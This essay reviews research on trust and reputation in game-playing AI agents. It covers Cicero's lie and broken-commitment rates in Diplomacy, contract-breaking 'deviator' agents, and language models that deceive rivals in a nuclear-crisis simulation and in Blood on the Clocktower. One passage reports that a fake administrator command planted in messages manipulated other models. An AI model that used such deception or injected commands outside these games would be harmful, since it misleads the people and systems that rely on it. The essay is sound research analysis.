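| Sender and recipient | Messages | Recipient thought it was a lie | Sender said it was a lie | Detected broken commitments | Suggestions that changed the recipient's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 14.4% | Not recorded | 0.76% | 10.9% |
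| Person to person | 2,276 | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | Not recorded | 5.3% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | Not recorded | Not recorded | 0.58% | 7.0% |

People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero and 45 of their messages to each other as lies. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* divides both numbers by all the messages that people sent. The resulting percentages, 3.7% and 0.6%, suggest that people lied to Cicero about six times as often as to each other. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other, so they had more chances to lie to it. When each number is divided by the messages sent to that kind of recipient, as in the table, people lied to Cicero between two and three times as often as to each other.

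### What people believed and what Cicero did

People suspected Cicero of lying about twice as often as they suspected each other, but by the program's count, Cicero broke commitments only half as often as they did. Taken at face value, these rates mean that people trusted Cicero less than each other even though it was more trustworthy.

The evidence that Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did is weaker than the evidence for the gap in trust. The percentages count broken commitments per message, which favours a talkative player, although a betrayed ally is unlikely to care how many other messages the attacker sent. Each copy of Cicero sent about 205 messages a game, and each person about 107. Per player, the detection program found about 1.3 broken commitments a game from Cicero and 1.4 from people, which is almost the same.

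The program also made many mistakes. When experts checked a sample of 4,792 messages, they agreed with only 20 of the 39 it had flagged. It missed 8 of the 28 broken commitments the experts found. Some false alarms came from short answers such as "Sure", from which the program inferred moves that nobody had mentioned.

These errors do not necessarily favour Cicero. The program wrongly flagged about 0.4% of the honest messages in the sample. If that rate was the same for all senders, removing the false alarms would lower Cicero's rate with people from 0.76% to about 0.36%, and people's rate with each other from 1.5% to about 1.1%, making Cicero look even better by comparison. But the false-alarm rate may well have depended on how a player wrote, and the researchers did not report it separately for Cicero and for people.

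A more serious limitation is that the program only checked moves. It could not detect a false promise of friendship, an invented excuse or a misleading reason. In one game, a person playing Italy agreed to an alliance with Turkey without meaning it, and the program missed this because there was no promised move to check. Cicero's own weaknesses were often of this kind. It could object to its own advice, or give a reason for a move that had nothing to do with how its planner had chosen it. A person who noticed this might well mark the message as a lie even if Cicero then made every move it had promised.

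People's suspicions were not very accurate either. They caught only 5 of the 45 lies they told each other, and they also suspected 157 messages that the senders had not marked as lies. Experts reviewed 289 suspected messages from a sample of the games and judged only 5 to be lies. Suspicions are therefore a poor guide to which messages were false, but they are better evidence of how much people trusted a player in general. Survey answers were consistent with that evidence. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players had communicated transparently, and 17% agreed that the AI players had.

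The safest conclusion is that Cicero kept its word about moves at least as well as people did, and people trusted it much less.

### Did they distrust Cicero because it was a machine?

Players guessed throughout the game which opponents were human. The researchers graded the guesses with an F-score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of machines a player identified with the share of the player's machine guesses that were correct. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game, and even people playing Cicero for the first time reached 0.77.

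These scores are less impressive than they look, because a player facing four machines and two people would score 0.80 by calling everyone a machine. The rise could mean that people learned to recognise Cicero's style, or that they became more willing to call anyone a machine. Players who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers, which suggests that people did learn to recognise it to some extent.

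Either way, people increasingly believed they were talking to a machine, and this may explain much of the distrust. As a rough comparison, *UNIDECOR* (2023), a collection of research data on deception, includes more than 13,000 messages from the human games recorded for *It Takes Two to Lie*. Fewer than 5% of them are labeled as intended or suspected lies. In the games with Cicero, people suspected 7.1% of the messages they got from each other. They suspected Cicero's messages at about three times the rate in the all-human games, or more. They may have been more suspicious of everyone because they could not be sure who was human.

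The two sets of games had different players and slightly different instructions about what to mark, so the comparison is loose. The study also doesn't show whether players distrusted Cicero because it was a machine or because of what it wrote. Researchers could test this by telling some players that Cicero was a person and others that it was a machine, then comparing how often each group suspected the same kinds of messages. Because Cicero's identity was secret in the league, Meta could have measured how much players there trusted it when they thought it was human, but it did not ask them which messages they believed.

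### Why people lied to Cicero

Lying to a player who won't retaliate carries little risk. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* suggests that people lied to Cicero more because they believed it did not hold grudges.

The belief was roughly correct. Dinan told Reddit users that many people make bad moves for revenge, while Cicero "is designed to take actions that are best for itself". Andrew Goff added that strong human players avoid revenge too. Cicero could become more cautious after a betrayal, but only until the betrayal dropped out of its models' input. But Noam Brown said that when all of Cicero's moves were equally good, for instance because it was certain to lose, it played as a person would, which could include retaliating.

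Ignoring grudges is sensible unless the other players know about it, in which case they have more reason to lie. Cicero's planner could not build a reputation for retaliating the way the monopolist in Kreps and Wilson's model did, by fighting early price wars. It would retaliate only if retaliation looked like a good move on the current board.

The survey had no question about grudges, so that explanation is plausible but untested. People may also have felt less guilty about lying to a machine, or lied to Cicero because it was usually winning. USC Viterbi reported that people lied to Cicero more once they recognised it as an AI, which fits all three explanations.

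Another possible reading is that people treated Cicero much as they would treat any opponent, and were more honest than usual with the few other humans at the table. In the games recorded for *It Takes Two to Lie*, senders marked 842 of 17,289 messages as lies, or 4.9%, according to *Should I Trust You?*. In the games with Cicero, people marked a similar share of their messages to Cicero as lies, 5.3%, but only 2.0% of their messages to each other.

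### How Cicero won without being trusted

Cicero had little way to detect silent distrust because its models did not read the marks that people put on its messages. An open complaint could change its forecast, but a person who marked a promise as a lie and replied politely gave it much less evidence of doubt. Cicero's planner would then predict the help that usually follows such a reply in games between people. A reputation model might have led Cicero to predict less help, or to choose promises that people could quickly see it keep.

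Cicero still won most of the games, probably because it chose its moves so well. Its suggestions changed people's plans only half as often as suggestions from other people did. This measure may be a little unfair to Cicero, because a suggestion counts as a success only if the recipient had not already planned the move, and Cicero deliberately proposed moves that the recipient was fairly likely to make. People changed Cicero's plans with just 8.6% of their suggestions, so their lies may not have gained them much.

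Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero's moves and messages separately in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, using Cicero as an adviser to human players. In twelve games with 41 people, they randomly chose on each turn whether each player would see Cicero's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither. Players gained slightly more supply centres when they saw suggested moves, and the most when they saw both moves and messages. They did worse when they saw only suggested messages.

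That pattern makes sense if Cicero's messages are useful mainly as part of a plan. Asking for support into Silesia helps a player who is going to attack Silesia, but can waste a partner's turn if the player doesn't attack. The effects were small, though, and people rarely used the suggested messages as written. Beginners accepted 6.3% of them and experienced players 3.4%, while beginners accepted about a third of the suggested moves. Gu and colleagues found that people often sent their own version of a suggested message, so the acceptance rates understate the suggestions' influence.

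Other copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats in Gu and colleagues' games, as they had in the 24 earlier ones. In those 24 games, each Cicero played alongside two to four copies of itself. If the human players would not work with it, it could often find a partner that used the same planner, could not recognise it as a machine and had no bias against machines. This matters for any claim that Cicero can do without trust, because a single Cicero distrusted by six human players would have had no such partner.

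In the league, Cicero played alone against six people who thought it was human, and it did well. Meta's experiment shows that Cicero could succeed among people who did not know it was a machine, and the later experiment shows that it could succeed among people who distrusted it when they were only some of the players. Neither tested it alone among six people who knew that it was a machine and might have hunted for it, as some no-press players had.

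### Short games with strangers

The format of the games also made trust less valuable than it is in most alliances. Suppose Germany's cooperation adds half a percentage point to Austria's final score every turn, and Austria could gain four points by attacking Germany once. If Germany would never cooperate again, Austria loses half a point for each remaining turn, so it comes out ahead by attacking whenever fewer than eight turns remain. In a league game of sixteen turns, that is most of the second half.

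Suppose the same people play ten games under their own names, and Germany's player remembers the attack and refuses to work with Austria's player in the other nine. Austria's player loses about eight points in each of those games as well, so a four-point gain no longer comes close to justifying the attack. The longer people expect to deal with each other, the more an agent loses if it cannot predict how a betrayal will affect its reputation.

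The 82 human players in the league filled 240 seats across Cicero's 40 games, so each met it about three times on average, and two met it eleven times. Because usernames were hidden, they couldn't recognize Cicero from one game to the next. They therefore couldn't hold an earlier betrayal against it or give it credit for promises it had kept.

Unlike the earlier games, the 24 later games included some people who played more than once and knew that the machine would be there. Their experience could give Cicero a reputation as a kind of player, even though no copy of it remembered earlier games. The belief that it did not hold grudges looks like such a reputation. It affected how people treated every copy of Cicero, and a copy could have learned about it only from what people wrote and did in the current game.

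Short turns probably helped Cicero too. With five or ten minutes to deal with six other players, people have little time to compare what Cicero says now with what it said two turns ago. Bakhtin and colleagues suggested longer negotiations as a harder test. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* also suggests that turns of fifteen minutes might improve the quality of the conversation, especially for beginners who struggled with the number of messages.

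Meta had originally planned to test Cicero in games with 24 hours for each turn. According to Dinan, it switched to five-minute turns because a slower game can take months, so it couldn't collect enough of them. People send about as many messages in slow games, but the messages are much longer, and players have more time to question a mistake. Goff pointed out that an AI that always answered within five minutes, at any hour, would also seem odd. A human ally would also have time to reread everything Cicero had promised since the start of the game, while Cicero's own models would still have room for only the last few turns.

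## Do negotiating agents that track how they are seen do better?

Cicero's games cannot show how much a reputation model would have helped, because Cicero never played with one. Better evidence comes from comparing agents that differ in how they model other players' views of them. Researchers have done this most carefully with simple bargaining games and formal contracts. Newer agents, built on general-purpose language models, write out how others might see them, but it is often unclear whether this affects their decisions.

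### Bargaining with a secret goal

In *Negotiating with other minds*, one of the cleanest comparisons, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) had computer agents play Colored Trails, a two-player game on a five-by-five board of coloured tiles. Each player starts in the middle with four coloured chips and a secret goal tile, and must hand in a chip of a tile's colour to move onto it. A player earns 100 points for each step towards the goal, 500 more for reaching it, and 50 for each unused chip. Before moving, the players take turns proposing how to redistribute the eight chips, until one of them accepts an offer or walks away.

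In one example, a player can take two steps and have two grey chips left over, scoring 300 points. Swapping both grey chips for a white one would let the player reach the goal and score 800. The partner may be glad to make that trade, depending on where their own goal is.

The agents had three designs:

- An *order-0* agent tracks only behaviour. It estimates the chance that a partner will accept an offer from how often similar offers have succeeded.
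- An *order-1* agent also puts itself in the partner's position. It works out from the partner's offers which tile they are heading for, and estimates which offers the partner expects it to accept.
- An *order-2* agent also assumes that the partner is trying to work out its own goal, and takes into account what each offer would reveal. In one position, it could make an offer that ruled out five of its twelve possible goal tiles, or one that ruled out only two.

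The order-1 agent, roughly like Cicero, predicts what its partner expects it to do. The order-2 agent also estimates what its partner thinks the agent wants. It keeps this estimate throughout the negotiation and updates it with every offer it makes.

Each agent also had a fixed learning speed, which set how much it adjusted to its partner's responses. Two order-0 agents could gain over 400 points between them at best. But each could get more for itself by adjusting more slowly, and if neither adjusted at all, they never reached a deal. Replacing one of them with an order-1 agent, which predicts its partner's expectations, prevented this breakdown, but the order-0 agent then took the larger share of the gains.

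The order-2 agent typically outscored an order-1 partner, whichever made the first offer, even when its picture of the partner's beliefs was inaccurate. Against an order-0 partner, it did no better than an order-1 agent would have. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) describes deeper reasoning about other minds as especially useful in negotiations with incomplete information. These simulations suggest that such reasoning helps only if the partner is trying to work out what the agent wants.

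People do try to work out how they are seen when they negotiate. De Weerd's team had 27 students play eight games against each of three agent designs. The students outscored the order-0 agent by 60 points on average, and the order-1 agent outscored them by 50. Neither side had a significant advantage in games with the order-2 agent, but the deals tended to be closer to the best possible joint outcome. Each design played on a different set of boards, which may explain some of these differences.

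Colored Trails does not test trust, because a deal takes effect as soon as a player accepts it. An order-2 agent can mislead its partner about its goal, but it has no promises to break. Its advantage comes from influencing what its partner believes about that goal, whereas a Diplomacy player also has to influence whether others believe it will keep its word.

### Agents that can break their agreements

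*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied broken promises in Diplomacy. It appeared in Nature Communications two weeks after Meta announced Cicero. The agents proposed contracts in a fixed notation instead of English. Each contract was either a promise of peace or an exact set of orders for both players on the next turn. An agent judged a contract by simulating the next turn with and without it.

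When agents always kept their contracts, those that could agree on exact orders won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. Those that could agree on peace contracts won up to 56% more often.

The researchers then added an agent called the Conditional Deviator. It agrees to a contract, assumes its partner will keep it, and chooses the move that leads to the best position next turn, even if that move breaks the contract. Cicero chose its moves similarly, though it treated its partner's cooperation as only probable. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as opponents that always kept their contracts and never retaliated.

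Retaliation changed this result. A *Sanctioning Agent* keeps its own contracts, but if a partner breaks one, it spends the rest of the game trying to harm that partner as well as to win. It chooses the move with the highest value of

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

where $V_i$ is its own chance of winning, $V_j$ is the chance of the player who broke the contract, and $\alpha$ was set to 1. Suppose Austria has broken a contract with Germany. One German move would give Germany a 20% chance of winning and Austria 25%, and another would give them 17% and 15%. Germany chooses the second move, giving up three percentage points to cost Austria ten.

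When most of the players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents. The Conditional Deviator used the same method in both experiments, so the difference came from how its victims responded. An agent that ignores the consequences of losing trust can do very well until it meets players who punish it. Cicero's opponents in the league could also retaliate, but they had less time to do so because their games were much shorter than Kramár's.

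The researchers also built a *Learned Deviator*, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one exceeds a set threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. To find the best thresholds, the team tried many combinations against six Sanctioning Agents, playing more than 40,000 games with each.

With the best thresholds, the Learned Deviator kept 99.8% of its peace contracts. In the few games where it broke one, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns, and it won 53% of those games. Overall, it won only 1.7% more often than the Sanctioning Agents. If every game had a winner, it would have won about 14.5% of games, compared with an equal share of 14.3%.

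The Learned Deviator behaves as though it values its reputation, but it doesn't estimate how much anyone trusts it. It calculates what it would gain now by deviating and how strong the other players would be afterwards. The researchers searched for thresholds that worked well, so the agent didn't have to calculate the effect on its reputation. Cicero's designers similarly decided in advance that honesty would be worthwhile.

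This shortcut works partly because Sanctioning Agents are predictable. Each one treats a partner as trustworthy until that partner breaks a contract with it, and as untrustworthy from then on. It ignores contracts the partner breaks with others. People can lose trust gradually, regain it after an apology, or change their minds because of a rumour. Fixed thresholds would probably do worse against people, but Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

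The defensive agents did not need to know how others saw them either. Both types needed only a record of what each partner had done. The simpler type, which stopped negotiating with anyone who had broken a contract with it, also did much better against Conditional Deviators than agents that went on trusting them. But punishing others hurts the agent doing it, and the researchers found that Sanctioning Agents might gain by giving it up. Their experiments show that reacting to other players' conduct can help an agent, and that an agent can adapt to being punished without modelling how others see it.

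### Language models that keep notes on relationships

Once general-purpose language models could follow the rules of Diplomacy, researchers no longer had to train a separate planner. They could ask a model to describe its relationships and let it read the description before acting.

Guan, Kong and colleagues (2024) built Richelieu, an early agent of this kind. Each turn, Richelieu identifies its allies and enemies, sets a goal, negotiates, and then chooses its orders. It scores other players' honesty by comparing their statements with their moves. Before writing a message, it considers whether the other player is lying, what they intend, whether they are an enemy, and whether to deceive them or change the relationship. None of these questions is about whether the other player trusts Richelieu.

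Richelieu could still learn from experience some of the harm that losing trust does. It played games against copies of itself, stored the goals it chose, and revised its rating of each goal according to what happened later. If betraying a neighbour led to trouble several turns afterwards, that goal could get a low score, which Richelieu would read when it considered something similar. Like the Learned Deviator's thresholds, such a memory can discourage betrayal without recording what anyone thinks of the agent.

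Guan and colleagues report that Richelieu played better than Cicero. But Richelieu differed from Cicero in almost every part, including the language model, so the result does not show that its notes were responsible. Even removing only its scores of other players' honesty would test whether it helps to judge them, not whether it helps to know how they judge Richelieu.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) made it easier to compare models under the same conditions. Its software describes the board in text, so almost any language model can play without special training. Each player keeps a private diary and labels every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. The software shows each player its own labels and diary along with the position, so they can affect its later decisions.

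Each tested model played France in 20 games against six copies of the small model Devstral-Small. Its score in each game depended on how many years it survived and how many supply centres it held, with a bonus for winning early. The researchers also recorded how the other players labelled it. These labels usually got worse as a player's army grew, since a large neighbour is a threat.

The two highest-scoring models were OpenAI's o3, which stayed on good terms with the other players even as it grew, and Kimi-K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which was much less popular. Yet o3 led by only 0.65 points, well within the range of chance. When the researchers ran the same test without messages, o3 led by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance. They suggest that good relationships may have held o3 back by making it reluctant to take territory from friendly players.

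The evidence for that explanation is weak. Going by the reported p-values, the two leads have standard errors of roughly 1.3 and 2.4 points, so the difference between them, about 2.5 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 2.7. Kimi-K2 might also have gained more from talking for some other reason, and o3 could have been popular simply because it wrote pleasant messages, without tracking what anyone thought of it.

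Duffy and colleagues also tested whether a player can repair a bad reputation. They set up a position in 1920 in which every other power labelled Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve its relationships, using one assigned method in each set of 20 trials. Lies and sincere apologies worked much more often than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. The other six powers were all copies of another small model, Mistral-Small, which was easy to deceive. Putting a fake administrator command in Turkey's messages succeeded about as often as the best of the other methods, and improved the labels more than twice as much.

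In every trial, Turkey had instructions to improve its standing, so the experiment compared ways of repairing a reputation. It did not compare players that know their reputation with players that don't. The experiment also measured changes in labels after one round of negotiation, but a power that stopped calling Turkey an enemy might still have attacked it.

### Asking a model how its rival judges it

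In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), language models had to write about how their opponents judged them before every decision. Two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, both chose simultaneously from 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 18 games against each other and three against copies of themselves, over 329 turns in total.

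Each turn had three stages. In the reflection stage, a model assessed whether its rival's actions matched the rival's announcements, how good its own judgement was, and how well the rival predicted the model's behaviour and assessed its credibility. It then forecast the rival's next action. Finally, it chose a public signal of what it would do and an actual action, which could differ from the signal.

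| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins and losses without a deadline | 6–0 | 0–4 | 1–3 |
| Wins and losses with a deadline | 2–4 | 6–2 | 3–5 |
| Average forecast error, in points | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Opponents' ratings of its recent signals as highly credible | 51% | 52% | 21% |

The points are on a scale, hidden from the models, that ran from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Over all the games, the models with more accurate forecasts won more often. But there were only three models, and they had different opponents to predict. The ranking also does not explain why Claude and GPT-5.2 swapped places when there was a deadline. The forecasts predicted what the rival would do, so their accuracy does not show whether a model knew its own reputation.

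A good reputation did not reliably help. Opponents judged Claude and GPT-5.2 about equally credible, yet without a deadline Claude won every game against other models and GPT-5.2 lost every one. Payne argues that opponents expected GPT-5.2 to hold back, so they treated taking its territory as safe. Players could not gain from a partner's help in this game because any territory one side won, the other lost. In Diplomacy, a reputation for keeping promises can win support for an attack, but in Payne's crises it mostly helped the rival judge how far it could go.

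Some models did write about using their reputations, which suggests they were tracking how they were seen. After the simulation accidentally made one of Gemini's actions more aggressive than it had chosen, Gemini wrote that its opponent now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and that it would take advantage of this. Other remarks are less convincing evidence of a reputation model. In a game between two copies of Claude, one mentioned its "unpredictable reputation" on the first turn, before it had done anything. It had read in its role description that the leader it was playing was unpredictable.

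### Did the reflections change the decisions?

The software passed each model's reflections to the later stages word for word, so they could have influenced the model's actions. Payne acknowledges that they might only have been commentary on choices the model would have made anyway, and finds evidence on both sides. Claude's stated limits on escalation matched its behaviour, but GPT-5.2 wrote during one of its defeats that its awareness was "not yet translating into strong corrective mechanisms", and then carried on as before.

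Payne's most dramatic example also leaves the question open. In a game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 had often made threats that went further than its actions. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat but launched only a conventional assault. On turn 19, it chose a series of nuclear strikes, which an accident in the simulation turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional attack, citing the gap between GPT-5.2's words and its actions. Payne writes that GPT-5.2 had "weaponized" its reputation for restraint.

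The reputation clearly helped to mislead Gemini, but it does not appear in the reasons Payne quotes from GPT-5.2. Those reasons were that GPT-5.2 was losing territory with the end of the game near, and that it needed to match a nuclear attack it expected from Gemini. Its signal for that turn also matched the action it chose. GPT-5.2 may therefore have benefited from being underestimated without having planned it or even noticed.

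It is also unclear how much the signals could deceive anyone. In describing the three stages, Payne writes that a model saw its rival's signal only on the next turn, along with the rival's action. In that case, a false signal could damage the sender's reputation but could not mislead the rival about the move it announced. But another passage describes signals as a way to communicate within the turn.

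Every model completed the reflection stage on every turn, so there were no games without it for comparison. The accidents are a partial substitute. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5%, 10% or 15% chance of an accident, depending on how risky the model had judged the situation. Only that model knew about the accident, so its rival saw what looked like deliberate escalation. An accident therefore changed how the rival was likely to see the model without changing what the model had intended.

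Researchers could compare what models did after escalating by accident with what they did after choosing the same action on purpose, in similar positions and at the same level of assessed risk. If a model acted to correct or exploit the false impression created by an accidental escalation, that would suggest its view of its own reputation affected its choices. The comparison would be imperfect, because a model that chooses a drastic action may already differ from one that reaches it by accident.

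### Managing suspicion in Blood on the Clocktower

Suspicion matters even more in Blood on the Clocktower, a party game in which a few players secretly belong to an evil team. Their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night, and each day all the players vote on whom to execute. The good team wins if it executes the Demon. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, 2026) reports on 386 games in which copies of one language model played as the good team and copies of another played as the evil team.

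In one game, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the evil team. The Demon was pretending to be the Investigator, a good player with information about who might be evil. A teammate privately volunteered to be accused, saying that it was expendable and that its exposure could "bolster" the Demon. The Demon made the accusation, and the other players executed the teammate. A good player whose power revealed the roles of executed players then confirmed that the teammate had been evil. The Demon became the most trusted player in the game, and the evil team won.

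Before the accusation, the teammate had predicted how it would change what others later thought of the Demon. Cicero's planner could not make this kind of forecast. The written reasoning was also a message to another player, who then acted on it, so it did more than accompany a decision. The Demon might have thought of the same plan alone, but the message was at least part of how the two coordinated.

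In another game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 played the evil team, and one of its members could become the new Demon if the old one died. When the good players correctly identified the Demon, she noted privately that they could not know she had taken over. She joined the calls for the execution and argued that if the game continued, they should next execute a player called the Saint. Executing the Saint would lose the game for the good team. Her plan relied on the others seeing her as an ally against the Demon.

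Patel chose these games because the play was impressive, so they show what the models can do but not how often they do it. GPT-6 Astra won about 92% of its games against Claude Opus 4.6, a model released seven months earlier. It may have managed suspicion better, but better reasoning about the rules and better teamwork may also have contributed. The benefit of managing suspicion would also be hard to carry over to Diplomacy, because a Demon that attracts suspicion is likely to be executed, while a distrusted Diplomacy player can still win by choosing better moves, as Cicero did.

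### Removing or changing the notes

The most direct test would be to edit what an agent has written about its reputation. In Payne's simulation, researchers could pause a game after the reflection stage and replace a sentence saying that the rival believes the model's threats with one saying that the rival thinks the model is bluffing. The model would then continue with the same position and history. If its choices stayed the same over many repetitions, the sentence probably had no effect on them. If they changed, the test would show that such notes can affect decisions, but not that they improve them.

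Testing whether the notes help would require comparing complete games with and without the question about reputation. The agents without it should answer another question of similar length, because small changes in a prompt can have large effects. Duffy and colleagues found that when Devstral-Small played France, more aggressive instructions raised its wins from three games in ten to nine in ten. A question about reputation might make a model more cautious, regardless of its answer.

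Removing the question might not remove the reputation model, because a language model could track how others see it without writing anything down, much as the transformers in *Beliefs in Feedback* tracked each agent. If agents did equally well without the question, their reputations might not matter, or the agents might still be tracking them internally. Researchers would need to examine the model's internal activity to tell which.

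Duffy and colleagues' software can replay a single turn of Diplomacy 30 to 120 times, using about an eightieth of the text that the same number of full games would need. Testing whether editing a diary entry such as "Germany no longer trusts us" changes a model's orders would therefore take fairly little computation. Measuring whether the entry helps the player would take more, because a player who protects its reputation gives something up now for help that may come several turns later.
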